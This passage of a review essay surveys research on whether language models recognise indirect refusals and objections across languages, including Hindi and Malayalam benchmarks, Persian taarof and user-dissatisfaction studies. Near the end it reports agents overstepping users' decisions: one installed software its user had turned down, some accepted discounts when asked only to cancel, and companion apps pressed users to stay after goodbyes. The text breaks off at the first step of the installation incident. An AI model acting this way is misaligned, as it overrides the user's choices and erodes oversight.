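In tests, language models have mistaken a soft refusal in Hindi for a plan to come and, conversely, a polite protest in Malayalam for a real refusal. Both mistakes come from relying too heavily on the literal words. It is hard to say how common they are among current assistants, because few of the test items are refusals and many of the models tested are old or small.

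### "Let's see, I'll try"

A Hindi speaker who doesn't want to accept an invitation may answer *dekhte hain, try karungi*, "Let's see, I'll try." *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but models predicted that the speaker intended to come.

VakyArth is a benchmark of 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A native speaker of each language wrote its items, often mixing in English words as people do in daily life. The items come in three formats. In the first, the model picks the best of four interpretations. In the second, it reads a remark or exchange and decides whether it supports a given statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third, it translates into English, and a program called COMET scores the translation.

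The table averages the scores for each language and type of item.

| Model | Picking an interpretation | Judging a statement | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 43% | 0.81 |
| Sarvam 105B | 77% | 43% | 0.66 |
| Command A 111B | 74% | 46% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 35% | 0.66 |
| Guessing | 25% | 33% | – |

All five models scored lower on judging statements than a program that always answered "contradicts", which was correct for 57.5% of the items. When a statement contradicted what the speaker meant, the models labelled it as supported by the speaker's words 54% of the time and gave the right answer only 23% of the time. They also tended to choose literal meanings in the multiple-choice questions, where 59% of their wrong answers were the literal one, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong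 answers.

Singh and colleagues don't report how many items are refusals. Refusals fall under speech acts, a category that also covers requests, offers and warnings and seems to have about ten items per language in each of the first two formats. There may be only a handful of refusals in the whole benchmark, so the reply to the invitation is best treated as an example of a possible error, not as evidence of how common that error is.

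The error may also depend on the question format. Four of the five models answered every Hindi multiple-choice question about speech acts correctly, and Qwen3 missed about one in ten. If the reply to the invitation is one of the speech-act questions, most of the mistakes must have come from another format. A model that wrongly agrees with the statement "she will come" might still choose "she is politely declining" from a list of options.

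The paper overstates some of the models' errors. It reports that all five models took a Punjabi aunt's remark that her relative looked thin as mockery, when such a remark normally expresses concern. But the detailed results show that four of the five answered "neutral", which neither accepts nor rejects that reading.

Several other errors involve idioms that are hard to understand without knowing the custom. When a Tamil mother tells departing guests *kai nenachittu po*, literally "wet your hands and go", she is inviting them to stay and eat, which no model recognised. The Hindi phrase "Let's see, I'll try" is different because English speakers use almost the same words to avoid saying no. A model that misses the refusal in Hindi may not be familiar with how Hindi speakers use the phrase, but it has surely encountered this kind of refusal before.

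### Refusals that start with the reasons

A language model can also miss a refusal written by another model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes safety tests in which one model judged whether others had refused harmful requests. English refusals began with something like "I cannot do", while Persian refusals usually began with an explanation. In many cases, the model being tested in Persian offered a legal or ethical alternative without saying that it was refusing.

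The judge missed Persian refusals unless they came at the start of the response, and it often overlooked even explicit ones because they were in the middle. Overlooking an explicit refusal is a more basic failure than taking a hint literally. Japanese speakers also tend to give their reasons before refusing, so a model that relies on the opening words could miss a user's refusal in the same way.

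### "It's nice outside"

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested whether models can tell when a Korean sentence means more than its literal content. They put each of 120 sentences in two situations. One of the sentences is 밖에 날씨가 좋네 (*bakke nalssiga jonne*), "It's nice outside." In the first situation, a husband says it when his wife, who is getting ready to go out, asks him about the weather. In the second, she says it to him after he has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest that they go out.

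The model had to choose among four descriptions of what the speaker was doing, such as giving information or making a suggestion. The researchers gave the same test to 52 Koreans in their twenties, none of whom had studied linguistics.

| | Correct when the sentence was direct | Correct when it was indirect |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
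| Mistral-large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Solar 10.7B (Korean) | 84.4% | 45.6% |

GPT-4, Mistral-large and Solar scored higher than people on the direct sentences, probably because they were more inclined to choose the literal description, which was correct for half the items, rather than because they understand plain Korean better than Koreans do. People and Claude 3 Opus slightly favoured non-literal descriptions and sometimes read a hidden purpose into a simple statement.

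Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had similar overall accuracy but made different errors. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the twelve models at 71.9%, with GPT-4 just behind at 71.4%, while people averaged 77.6%. GPT-4 missed 42% of the indirect meanings and Claude 3 Opus missed 25%, but Claude 3 Opus got twice as many of the direct sentences wrong as GPT-4 did. If they made the same kinds of errors with a user's replies, GPT-4 would miss more refusals and Claude 3 Opus would more often read an indirect meaning into a direct reply.

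The test has no category for refusals. The closest example may be a restaurant employee who tells people waiting outside, "It's sold out." Koo and colleagues label this a suggestion to go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all twelve models chose "giving information", so the label is probably wrong. The employee is both giving information and turning the customers away, but the test allows only one answer.

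Indirect requests and suggestions were the hardest type for people and for eleven of the twelve models. People recognised 72% of them, Claude 3 Opus 63% and Mistral-large 38%. Almost everyone understood a speaker who pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold." Bare statements of fact were harder to recognise as requests, which matters for refusals because many excuses are statements of fact too. All the models date from early 2024 or before.

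### Waiting for the boss

An excuse can also be sincere. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (Wang, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) includes a Turkish example in which someone asks, "Are you going to Teoman's concert?" and the other person replies, "My boss hasn't told me next month's plan." The reply sounds similar to "I have to work", but the speaker may want to go. The researchers label it "middle", meaning neither yes nor no.

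Wang and colleagues collected 600 questions with indirect answers in each of Chinese and Turkish, and 300 in each of Hindi, Korean, Bangla, Spanish, Nepali and Persian. Their sources included social media posts and telephone calls. In one Korean example, a customer who thinks he has a cold asks for headache medicine and is told "I'll just give you cold medicine", which refuses his request by proposing an alternative.

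For each language, the researchers trained a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model. The models correctly labelled between 32% (Spanish) and 69% (Turkish and Nepali) of the answers that meant no. They did far worse on "middle" answers, correctly labelling between 3% (Hindi) and 42% (Bangla). This is partly because the researchers gathered much of the training data automatically from answers containing words such as "yes" and "no", so those examples included no undecided speakers.

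In one example, a Bangla speaker was asked whether he had a dog and answered that his wife was afraid of dogs. The model mistook this for a yes, perhaps because both sentences mention dogs. The researchers also tested ChatGPT on 30 items per language, and it did worse on average than their trained models. These results are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what assistants can do now.

### Are some languages harder than others?

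Koo and colleagues link the difficulty models have with Korean to Edward Hall's idea of high-context communication. If that were the main reason, models should also do badly in Chinese, which Koo and colleagues class as high-context too, and better in languages that aren't usually considered high-context.

By 2023, GPT-4 had already matched native speakers on a test of implied meaning in Chinese. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, based on dialogues from the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. In one dialogue, a young woman lets slip that she sneaked out of her parents' house, then pretends she meant that she skated out, because the character 溜 (*liū*) can mean either. GPT-4 answered 94% of the questions correctly, while ten native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32.

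GPT-4 may have seen the show's scripts or discussions of it during training, which would have made the questions easier. The seven other models scored between 24% and 78.5%, so Chinese dialogue was still hard for most of them. CausalLM, the second-best model, did much worse when it had to explain the remarks in its own words. Readers rated its explanations 2.33 for reasonableness, below GPT-3.5's 3.17, although GPT-3.5 had answered only 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

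The same divide between stronger and weaker models appears in Italian. In *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, Orsini and Brunato asked people and models to rate possible meanings from 1 (implausible) to 5 (very plausible). In one story, Fausto wants a new suit but doesn't trust his own taste, so he asks Margherita, "Are you at work tomorrow morning?", hoping she will come shopping. For hints like this, which have no fixed form, people rated the implied meaning 4.22 on average and the literal meaning 3.33. GPT-4o's ratings were similar, at 4.76 and 3.24. Llama 3 8B rated the literal meaning a full point higher than the implied one.

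*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) tested models on implied meanings and plain statements in Slovene. GPT-5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, people about 85%, and four open models between 43% and 77%. One category covers replies that at first seem irrelevant to the question, as many excuses do. In that category, GPT-5 scored 85%, close to the human score, and the weakest open model scored 44%.

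Brglez and Vintar adapted their questions from an earlier benchmark on which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had done better in Korean (87% and 81%) than in English (85% and 75%). These scores are some evidence against the theory that Korean leaves too much unsaid for a model to follow. But English was at a disadvantage, because the questions were originally in Korean and Brglez and Vintar found parts of the English translation hard to understand.

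Across these studies, the strength of the model seems to matter more than whether the language is considered high-context. However, the Italian and Slovene tests can't show much about whether models understand local customs. The Slovene translators replaced anything that would puzzle a local reader, in one case changing a forest resort to a cabin. A model may do well on such questions without knowing that, in some places, a guest who wants coffee is supposed to refuse it first.

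### A "no" that custom requires

In Iran, an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and offers them some should normally decline at first and accept only after another offer. This is part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which what people say often differs from what they mean. The first "no" is a ritual refusal to show that the employee doesn't want to cause any trouble, and the boss offers again to show that the first offer was sincere.

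Offers can be rituals as well. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer isn't meant literally, so the passenger should insist on paying rather than thank the driver and leave. Under taarof, people should also play down compliments and offer good seats to someone older or more senior.

A visitor can't simply decline every offer once, because some should be accepted the first time. If an employee brings a traditional drink from her culture to a meeting and offers it to the head of the company, he should try it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. A student whose cooking instructor wants an opinion on a cake should also taste it.

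*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules to build TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. Taarof is expected in about 70% of them and out of place in the rest. The researchers based the expected behaviour on academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed everything. GPT-4 wrote two variations of each original scenario, so many of the scenarios are close copies of one another. The paper mentions 100 originals, but with two variations of each, 450 scenarios would require 150.

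A model reads the setting, the two roles and what the other person says, then writes a reply. GPT-4 judges whether the reply fits a description of the expected behaviour. Its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of the 50 replies the researchers checked. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with further training on Persian.

They also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people: eleven native Persian speakers, eleven heritage speakers, and eleven people with no Iranian background.

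| | Correct where taarof is called for | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. Their high scores in the last column don't show that they knew when to avoid taarof, because someone who had never heard of it would usually accept the drink and taste the cake, and would be right by luck.

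Being polite by English standards did little to help models meet Persian expectations. A program that rates English politeness classed 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof. When a male colleague offered to share his lunch, one model accepted straight away, in words an English speaker would find nothing wrong with: "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some."

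Some replies matched the custom for bad reasons. GPT-4o turned down a woman's lunch, saying that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders", though taarof calls for a refusal regardless of gender. It gave the expected kind of reply to women in 43.6% of scenarios and to men in 30.9%, even though the rules were the same. The model often relied on ideas such as "men should pay", so its higher score with women doesn't show that it understood taarof better with them.

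### The same scenario in Persian

All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. Where taarof was called for, DeepSeek V3's score rose by 32 percentage points, from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. Llama 3 and Dorna improved by 12.8 and 11.0 points.

The English scenarios already stated that the conversation took place in Iran. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed the country, the scores of the three larger models hardly changed, so these models had made little use of that information. They had apparently learned a good deal about taarof from Persian text but didn't apply it in English. If so, an assistant may handle an Iranian user's customs less well when she writes in English than when she writes in Persian, even if she says where she is from.

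The researchers also found that Llama 3 could learn much of the custom quickly. They held back 105 scenarios for testing and kept variations of them out of the training data. Where taarof was called for, Llama 3 initially scored 37.2%. Adding twelve examples to the prompt raised this to 57.6%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate suitable replies, reached 59.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, reached 79.5%.

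That last figure is close to the 81.8% for native speakers, though they answered a different set of scenarios. The trained model's score also rose where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it hadn't simply learned to decline everything. However, the percentages imply only 27 such scenarios, so this increase amounts to two more correct replies. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training examples and graded the answers, which may have favoured a model trained to sound like GPT-4.

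Twelve examples improved Llama 3's performance almost as much as supervised fine-tuning on hundreds. This suggests that the model had already learned some of the custom and mainly needed a cue that it applied.

### Making a ritual refusal and hearing one

Only 25.5% of the scenarios test what Gohari Sadr and colleagues call recognition, in which the model must identify a stock taarof phrase and respond suitably. In the rest, the model must start or continue a ritual exchange. Even in many recognition scenarios, the user makes an offer and the model refuses it. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can follow Iranian etiquette itself. The Japanese items that ask a model to complete a refusal also test how it speaks.

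An assistant is more often in the host's position. It offers to do something, the user declines, and it has to decide whether the refusal is final. A few scenarios come close to this. In one, the speaker suggests meeting at his home next time, and his friend replies, "No, it's better to come to my home." The speaker should repeat his invitation. One non-Iranian participant compromised by agreeing to visit the friend first, to avoid seeming rude.

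The expected reply can also conflict with what someone wants. In one scenario, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee with a seafood allergy. In the benchmark's expected reply, the employee doesn't mention the allergy at first. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 welcomed the idea and added that it would choose a restaurant that served sushi without seafood. The researchers list this as a failure, but an assistant helping a real employee answer the invitation should suggest a reply like Llama 3's.

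All five models date from 2024, yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the results as clearly showing how far "frontier models" fall short of native speakers. Current models are far more capable, and the gains from Persian prompts and a few examples suggest that some of the gap was easy to close. But researchers would need to test newer models in both English and Persian, using conversations in which the user is the one refusing.

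### Why simple rules fail

VakyArth includes a ritual refusal that models can misinterpret. At a wedding, a young Malayalam speaker accepts money from an older relative while saying *ithonnum vendaayirunnu*, "This wasn't necessary." Custom requires the protest, and taking the money shows that the speaker is accepting it. Singh and colleagues report that models predicted a genuine rejection. Taking the words literally led the models to predict a refusal that wasn't there, just as it led them to miss the one in "Let's see, I'll try."

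An assistant that treated every hedge as a no might avoid missing soft refusals like the one in the Hindi invitation, but it would fail for the Turkish speaker, who could lose a concert ticket because the boss hadn't planned next month yet. It would also fail for an Iranian guest who says she doesn't want to be any trouble but expects to hear the offer again.

Treating every refusal as final has a similar problem. Suppose that 100 guests all decline a first cup of tea because custom requires it. Forty really don't want tea and will keep refusing. Of the sixty who do, thirty accept the second offer and 27 accept the third. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a repeated refusal can reveal. The share of refusals that are genuine is:

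- after the first offer, 40 / 100, or 40%
- after the second, 40 / (40 + 30), or 57%
- after the third, 40 / (40 + 3), or 93%

If the host stops offering after one refusal, sixty guests who wanted a drink don't get one. In a community without the custom of refusing at first out of politeness, nearly all the guests who declined the first cup would mean it, and a host who kept asking would annoy them. Even in Iran, a guest who is full may have to insist firmly before the host believes them.

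In one TaarofBench scenario, a guest has already turned down chocolate a couple of times, and meant it, because he is full. The host follows custom and insists, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." According to the benchmark, the guest should accept out of respect, even if he doesn't intend to eat it. A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

Persian heritage speakers gave the expected reply in 60% of the scenarios that called for taarof, so an assistant that guessed from a Persian name would often apply the custom to someone who doesn't follow it. As with Japanese, the language of the conversation may be a better clue. People may also be less likely to use ritual refusals with software, since an assistant gives up nothing of its own when it offers to send an email.

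In taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, a guest's first refusal of a drink usually gives the host a reason to offer again, but the guest still has to accept before drinking it. A user's first "no" to an agent's offer to send an email might also be a ritual, but that would justify at most another offer, not sending the email.

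## Do assistants notice when the user objects to them?

Assistants often don't notice when a user objects to them, but many users who dislike an answer also give no sign of it. Most tests so far have used objections directed at someone other than the model. A user who is unhappy with the assistant may ask again in slightly different words, type "SHORTER", or close the window.

### Are people indirect with chatbots?

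Many people say they are polite to chatbots, even though software has no face to lose. In Britain, 70% say "please" or "thank you" to AI, according to Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, and 67% do so at least sometimes, according to Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and India were the only countries where more than half regularly used such words, according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025). But a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbot, according to Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*.

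Polite wording is much rarer in the messages themselves. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) examined 2,000 English messages from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. The share of requests and questions with any polite wording fell from 16.2% to 10.9% between the two years. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who says thank you in one message out of ten may well describe herself as polite.

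Indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7% over the same period. Polite questions such as "Can you translate this song?" fell from 24.8% to 12.4% of indirect requests, while fragments and pasted text with no instruction rose from 23.8% to 40.0%. Someone who types "to English" is saving effort rather than being polite. The sample is limited because people chose which conversations to share, ChatGPT's users changed between the two years, and it covers requests, not refusals. Still, users used to being understood from a fragment may expect a fragment to be enough when they object, too.

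Most direct comparisons find that users are less polite to machines than to people. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a language model rate customers' messages to human staff and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in clarity or strength of emotion. Customers wrote these messages while explaining what they wanted, so we can learn little from them about how people react to a bad answer.

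The closest evidence on saying no is *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023). A human or a robot asked 40 participants questions that invited an awkward "no". Participants used more indirect politeness in negative answers to the human than to the robot. In *Do We Mitigate Face Threatening Acts*, German speakers assembled a shelf with either a person or a robotic arm. They gave the arm more direct commands but also used more stock polite forms with it, and kept subtler softening for the human partner.

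People keep some conversational habits when they talk to language models. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people in eight languages adapted their vocabulary to a language model about as much as they do to another person. The researchers suspect this happens unconsciously once a machine writes fluently. People might also keep the habit of refusing indirectly, though picking up someone's words is different from trying not to offend them.

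Many objections to chatbots are direct. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples such as "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong", which a model can hardly misinterpret. Tests that use simulated users may also get the mix of tones wrong. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), users played by language models were always polite, while real users were mostly neutral and rarely rude.

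None of these studies compares how Japanese and English speakers refuse a chatbot. Šekrst and Karlić warn against applying their results to Japanese, where grammar marks politeness in nearly every sentence and a count of polite words would measure something different. LMU Munich's *Philosophy* describes economic games in which people in the United States and Europe took advantage of machines significantly more often than people in Japan did. The researchers suggest that Westerners feel guilty about exploiting a human but not a machine. If Japanese users treat machines more like people, the way they refuse a chatbot may also be closer to the way they refuse a person. But someone who cooperates with a machine in a game for money could still tell it bluntly that its answer is wrong.

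### Finding the answers that users disliked

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether a user's message shows that they disliked the answer before it. They used real ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that left them dissatisfied. In the English set, which has 107 dialogues and 824 user messages, the task was to pick out the 147 messages (17.8%) that came straight after a marked answer.

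Saito and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of accuracy, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 82.2% of the time. Precision is the share of flagged messages that followed a disliked answer. Recall is the share of all messages following a disliked answer that the program flagged. Flagging more messages usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area combines the results at every flagging threshold into one number.

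Suppose a program ranks ten messages from most to least suspicious, and the two that followed disliked answers come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first message and 2/4 at the fourth. The average of these, 75%, is roughly the area. A perfect ranking scores 100%. In Saito and colleagues' data, a random ranking would score about 17.8%, because about that share of the messages it picked would be correct wherever the program stopped.

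The table gives the scores for three of the methods.

| What the program saw | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | 32.0 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| The user's next message | 33.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Both of these | 33.0 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2 | 23.7 | 32.8 |

BERT-small, an old language model that the researchers trained on part of the data, had the highest score, 33.2. This is well above chance but far from reliable. At a typical threshold, about two in three of its alarms would be false.

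BERT-small scored 32.0 from the assistant's answer alone, almost as high as its score with the user's reaction. Its results are therefore weak evidence that users' words reveal when they dislike an answer. Some disliked answers may be easy to recognise without the reaction, for instance because the assistant is already apologising for an earlier mistake. Messages from the same dialogue could also appear in both the training and test data, which may have helped BERT-small recognise conversations that had gone badly.

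GPT-5.1 is better evidence on users' words, because it did significantly better with the user's message than with the assistant's answer. It received no training for the task, and two worked examples raised its score only from 25.9 to 26.1. However, comparing it with BERT-small is somewhat unfair. BERT-small gave each message a probability, while the prompt asked GPT-5.1 for a plain 1 or 0, which leaves all the flagged messages tied. For a model that only answers yes or no, the area is roughly

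precision × recall + 0.178 × (1 − recall)

A model that flagged 39% of the messages after disliked answers, and was right in 39% of the cases it flagged, would score about 26. Such a model would be more useful than the gap between 26 and 33 suggests, though it would still miss most of those messages. The prompt also told GPT-5.1 to flag a message if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", which encourages it to see dissatisfaction where there is none.

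GPT-5.1 did worst when it saw both the answer and the user's reply, although a real assistant always has both. In one case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function, and the user replied with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged this as dissatisfaction, perhaps because the code seemed unrelated to the answer. People sometimes change the subject to avoid saying no, but they also do it because they are ready for the next step.

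GPT-5.1 is also well behind today's leading models. In this test it was still reading conversations it took no part in, and its prompt told it to look for dissatisfaction, so the scores don't measure whether it would have noticed the same signs while trying to answer the user's question.

### Why "SHORTER" needs the message before it

The outlier detector in the table instead converts each message into a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, then looks for messages that lie unusually far from their neighbours. It scored 20.0, barely above chance, using only the user's latest message, and 32.8 when her previous message was added. Two of the three other outlier methods improved by about nine points with the same type of numerical representation, and the third by about four.

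One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches. The assistant wrote one, and the user replied "SHORTER". By itself, the word could be an ordinary instruction, but after the original request it is clearly a demand to redo the bio, which suggests that the user was unsatisfied with the first attempt.

Saito and colleagues compared 30 messages that became easier to detect when the previous message was included with 24 that were easy to detect either way. Messages in the first group averaged 10.4 words and those in the second 27.6, so the previous message may help partly because short messages contain little information. The first group also differed more in style from what the user had written just before. For example, a user who goes from a full question to three clipped words may be losing patience.

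Changes in style can't reveal dissatisfaction when a user simply repeats her request. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then wrote "5 more". She had marked the list in between as unsatisfying, but the outlier method missed this because the two requests were nearly identical in style. Most readers would probably miss it too, since someone delighted with the list could have written the same thing.

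The previous message helped little or not at all on the three smaller sets in other languages that Saito and colleagues tested. In Japanese, where chance was 26.1, the same outlier method scored 31.7 without the previous message and 30.7 with it. The researchers suggest that the signs of dissatisfaction may vary between languages and cultures. But the Japanese set has only 26 dialogues, the Polish set 20 and the Spanish set six. The sets also had too few messages for training, so the method had to compare the test messages with one another.

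One Japanese example also doesn't fit the idea that Japanese users hide their dissatisfaction. A user asked about a television drama, and the assistant answered that no repeats were scheduled. The user replied 違うよ 現在地上波で放送中のやつだよ (*chigau yo, genzai chijōha de hōsō-chū no yatsu da yo*), "No, the one that's on television now." The user corrected the assistant openly but hadn't marked the answer as unsatisfying, so people can tell an assistant that it is wrong without minding very much.

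### Objections that leave no trace

Saito and colleagues started with 157 English dialogues and removed 50 because the user wrote nothing after the answer she disliked. In nearly a third of the dialogues, therefore, there was no next message in which a program could find the objection. Takahashi and Beebe list walking away as a way to refuse, and a user can do it to a chatbot without consequence. Satisfied users also stop writing, so the assistant can't learn much from the silence.

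Some users who did reply may have shown no sign of objecting either. A person can dislike an answer, decide that it will do, and ask her next question in an ordinary tone. An objection counts as missed only if a careful reader could have found it in the text, so a model that doesn't flag her message hasn't misread it.

Saito and colleagues' scores combine signs of dissatisfaction that the models overlooked with dissatisfaction that the messages never showed. Their labels show that the user was dissatisfied, but not whether her message gave any sign of it. To separate the two, researchers would need to have people read the same 824 messages and guess which ones followed a disliked answer. If those readers also scored about 33, most of the dissatisfaction the models missed would be undetectable from the messages, whereas a score of 70 would mean the models were missing many signs that people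 can recognise.

Labels from onlookers have the opposite weakness, because a reader may see an objection that the user didn't mean. Earlier studies cited by Saito and colleagues found that onlookers' judgments of people's emotions often differ from what those people report. An onlooker would probably mislabel the Japanese television fan as dissatisfied and the user who wanted five more uses for a brick as satisfied.

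### What onlookers see in users' replies

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations and marked every user message after the first that contained feedback on the assistant's answer. They took 75 of the conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare models, and 34 from WildChat, where people use a free chatbot for ordinary tasks. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message contained feedback had a kappa of 0.70, which is good, though they still disagreed on some messages.

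Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages from LMSYS and 30 of 34 from WildChat, and in most later messages too. Nearly all of it was negative. The LMSYS figures are probably too high for conversations in general, because the researchers reused conversations in which an earlier team had already found feedback.

These figures are far above the 17.8% in Saito and colleagues' data, partly because Liu and colleagues define negative feedback broadly. Their definition covers telling the assistant that it is wrong, with or without a correction, rephrasing a request, and asking for missing information. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts because it implies that the first plot wasn't quite what the user wanted. However, the user may have been happy with the plot and only thought of the label after seeing it.

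Outside readers had found the feedback from the text alone, so a model could in principle find it too. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback when it had to label whole conversations, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. It found 69.2% in an easier version with short excerpts that all ended in feedback. Whole conversations may be harder because the model has to judge many messages at once, most of them requests that could count as either feedback or a new task. The study's accuracy figures are harder to reconcile, since the model scored 41.6% when choosing between feedback and no feedback, but 55.4% when it also had to say whether the feedback was positive or negative, which should be harder.

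Companies could in principle train assistants on all these complaints. Liu and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, using what the user had said. They trained two small models on the rewritten answers and others on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. These are the results with conversations from WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

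| Model and test | Before training | Trained on new answers | Trained on answers that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people for the test, but worsened them on WildBench, where requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes from users who left something unsaid may then over-read these requests and follow the stated wishes less closely.

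Praise is also a risky signal, because some users thanked a model for answering a request it should have refused. A company that rewarded every praised answer would reward some harmful ones.

### Following the latest message

A user's messages can also conflict without the user complaining. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) describes a user who wants a trip planned for his wife and children, away from crowds, and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Neither suits small children, but he hasn't said that the children are no longer coming. Wang and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. It differs from an explicit revision, such as "change it to a trip for two", in which the user openly replaces what he said before.

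They tested 16 models on 60 such conflicts, in Chinese and English. First, each model wrote the assistant's next reply, with no hint that anything might be wrong, and a second model judged whether the reply recognised the conflict. This is much closer to ordinary use than asking a model to label a log. The models recognised only 19.8% of the conflicts on average, and otherwise tended to do what the latest message asked. The researchers then showed the models the same dialogues and asked them to classify the last message as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or neither.

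| Model | Recognised when replying | Recognised when classifying |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 19.8% | 25.0% |

Kimi and Claude evidently recognised some conflicts that they didn't mention in their replies. Part of the problem for them is that they don't check for conflicts, or don't treat them as worth raising. GPT-5.5, by contrast, recognised 18 of the 60 conflicts in its replies but labelled only seven correctly. It may define conflict more strictly when labelling, but still mention a possible difficulty when it writes an itinerary. A model's score on a classification test may therefore not predict how it treats its own user.

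The first column may understate how often the models detected the conflict. A reply counted as correct only if it recognised the conflict, so an assistant that chose an early concert and a restaurant with a children's menu without mentioning the conflict could have failed. But classification was also hard for the models, and Wang and colleagues found that models that chose the wrong label had usually failed to identify which requirements clashed.

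The ability seems fairly easy to improve. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 2,487 artificial examples to check each message before a larger assistant replied. After the first stage of training, it scored 79.5% overall on the full benchmark of 300 dialogues, compared with 72.3% for Kimi, the best of the untrained models. Some of that gain may come from learning the researchers' exact boundaries between the three categories, since the training examples follow the same definitions as the benchmark.

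An implicit conflict is not necessarily an objection. The father may have forgotten about bedtime, or found a babysitter, in which case following his latest message would be right. He may also no longer want the family-friendly plan and be avoiding it without saying so, as people do when they answer an invitation by proposing something else. The labels in this benchmark record that two requirements are hard to combine, not what the user intended. Even without knowing which explanation is true, an assistant can mention that the jazz show starts at eleven and the children would be with him.

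## What goes wrong when an assistant takes reluctance for agreement?

In one well-documented case, an agent took a filler word for permission and installed software that its user had turned down six hours earlier. In tests, some agents accepted discounts for users who had asked only to cancel a subscription. Companion apps often try to stop users from leaving after they say goodbye, although the apps' replies show that they recognised the goodbye.

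### "Continué"

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six agents for its daily work. The main agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run commands on the lab's system without anyone checking them first. Another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The events went as follows:

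1. The head researcher tells both agents about a software tool. The main agent recommends "immediate installation", but the reviewing agent objects that nobody has examined its security or shown a need for it. The researcher agrees to hold off.
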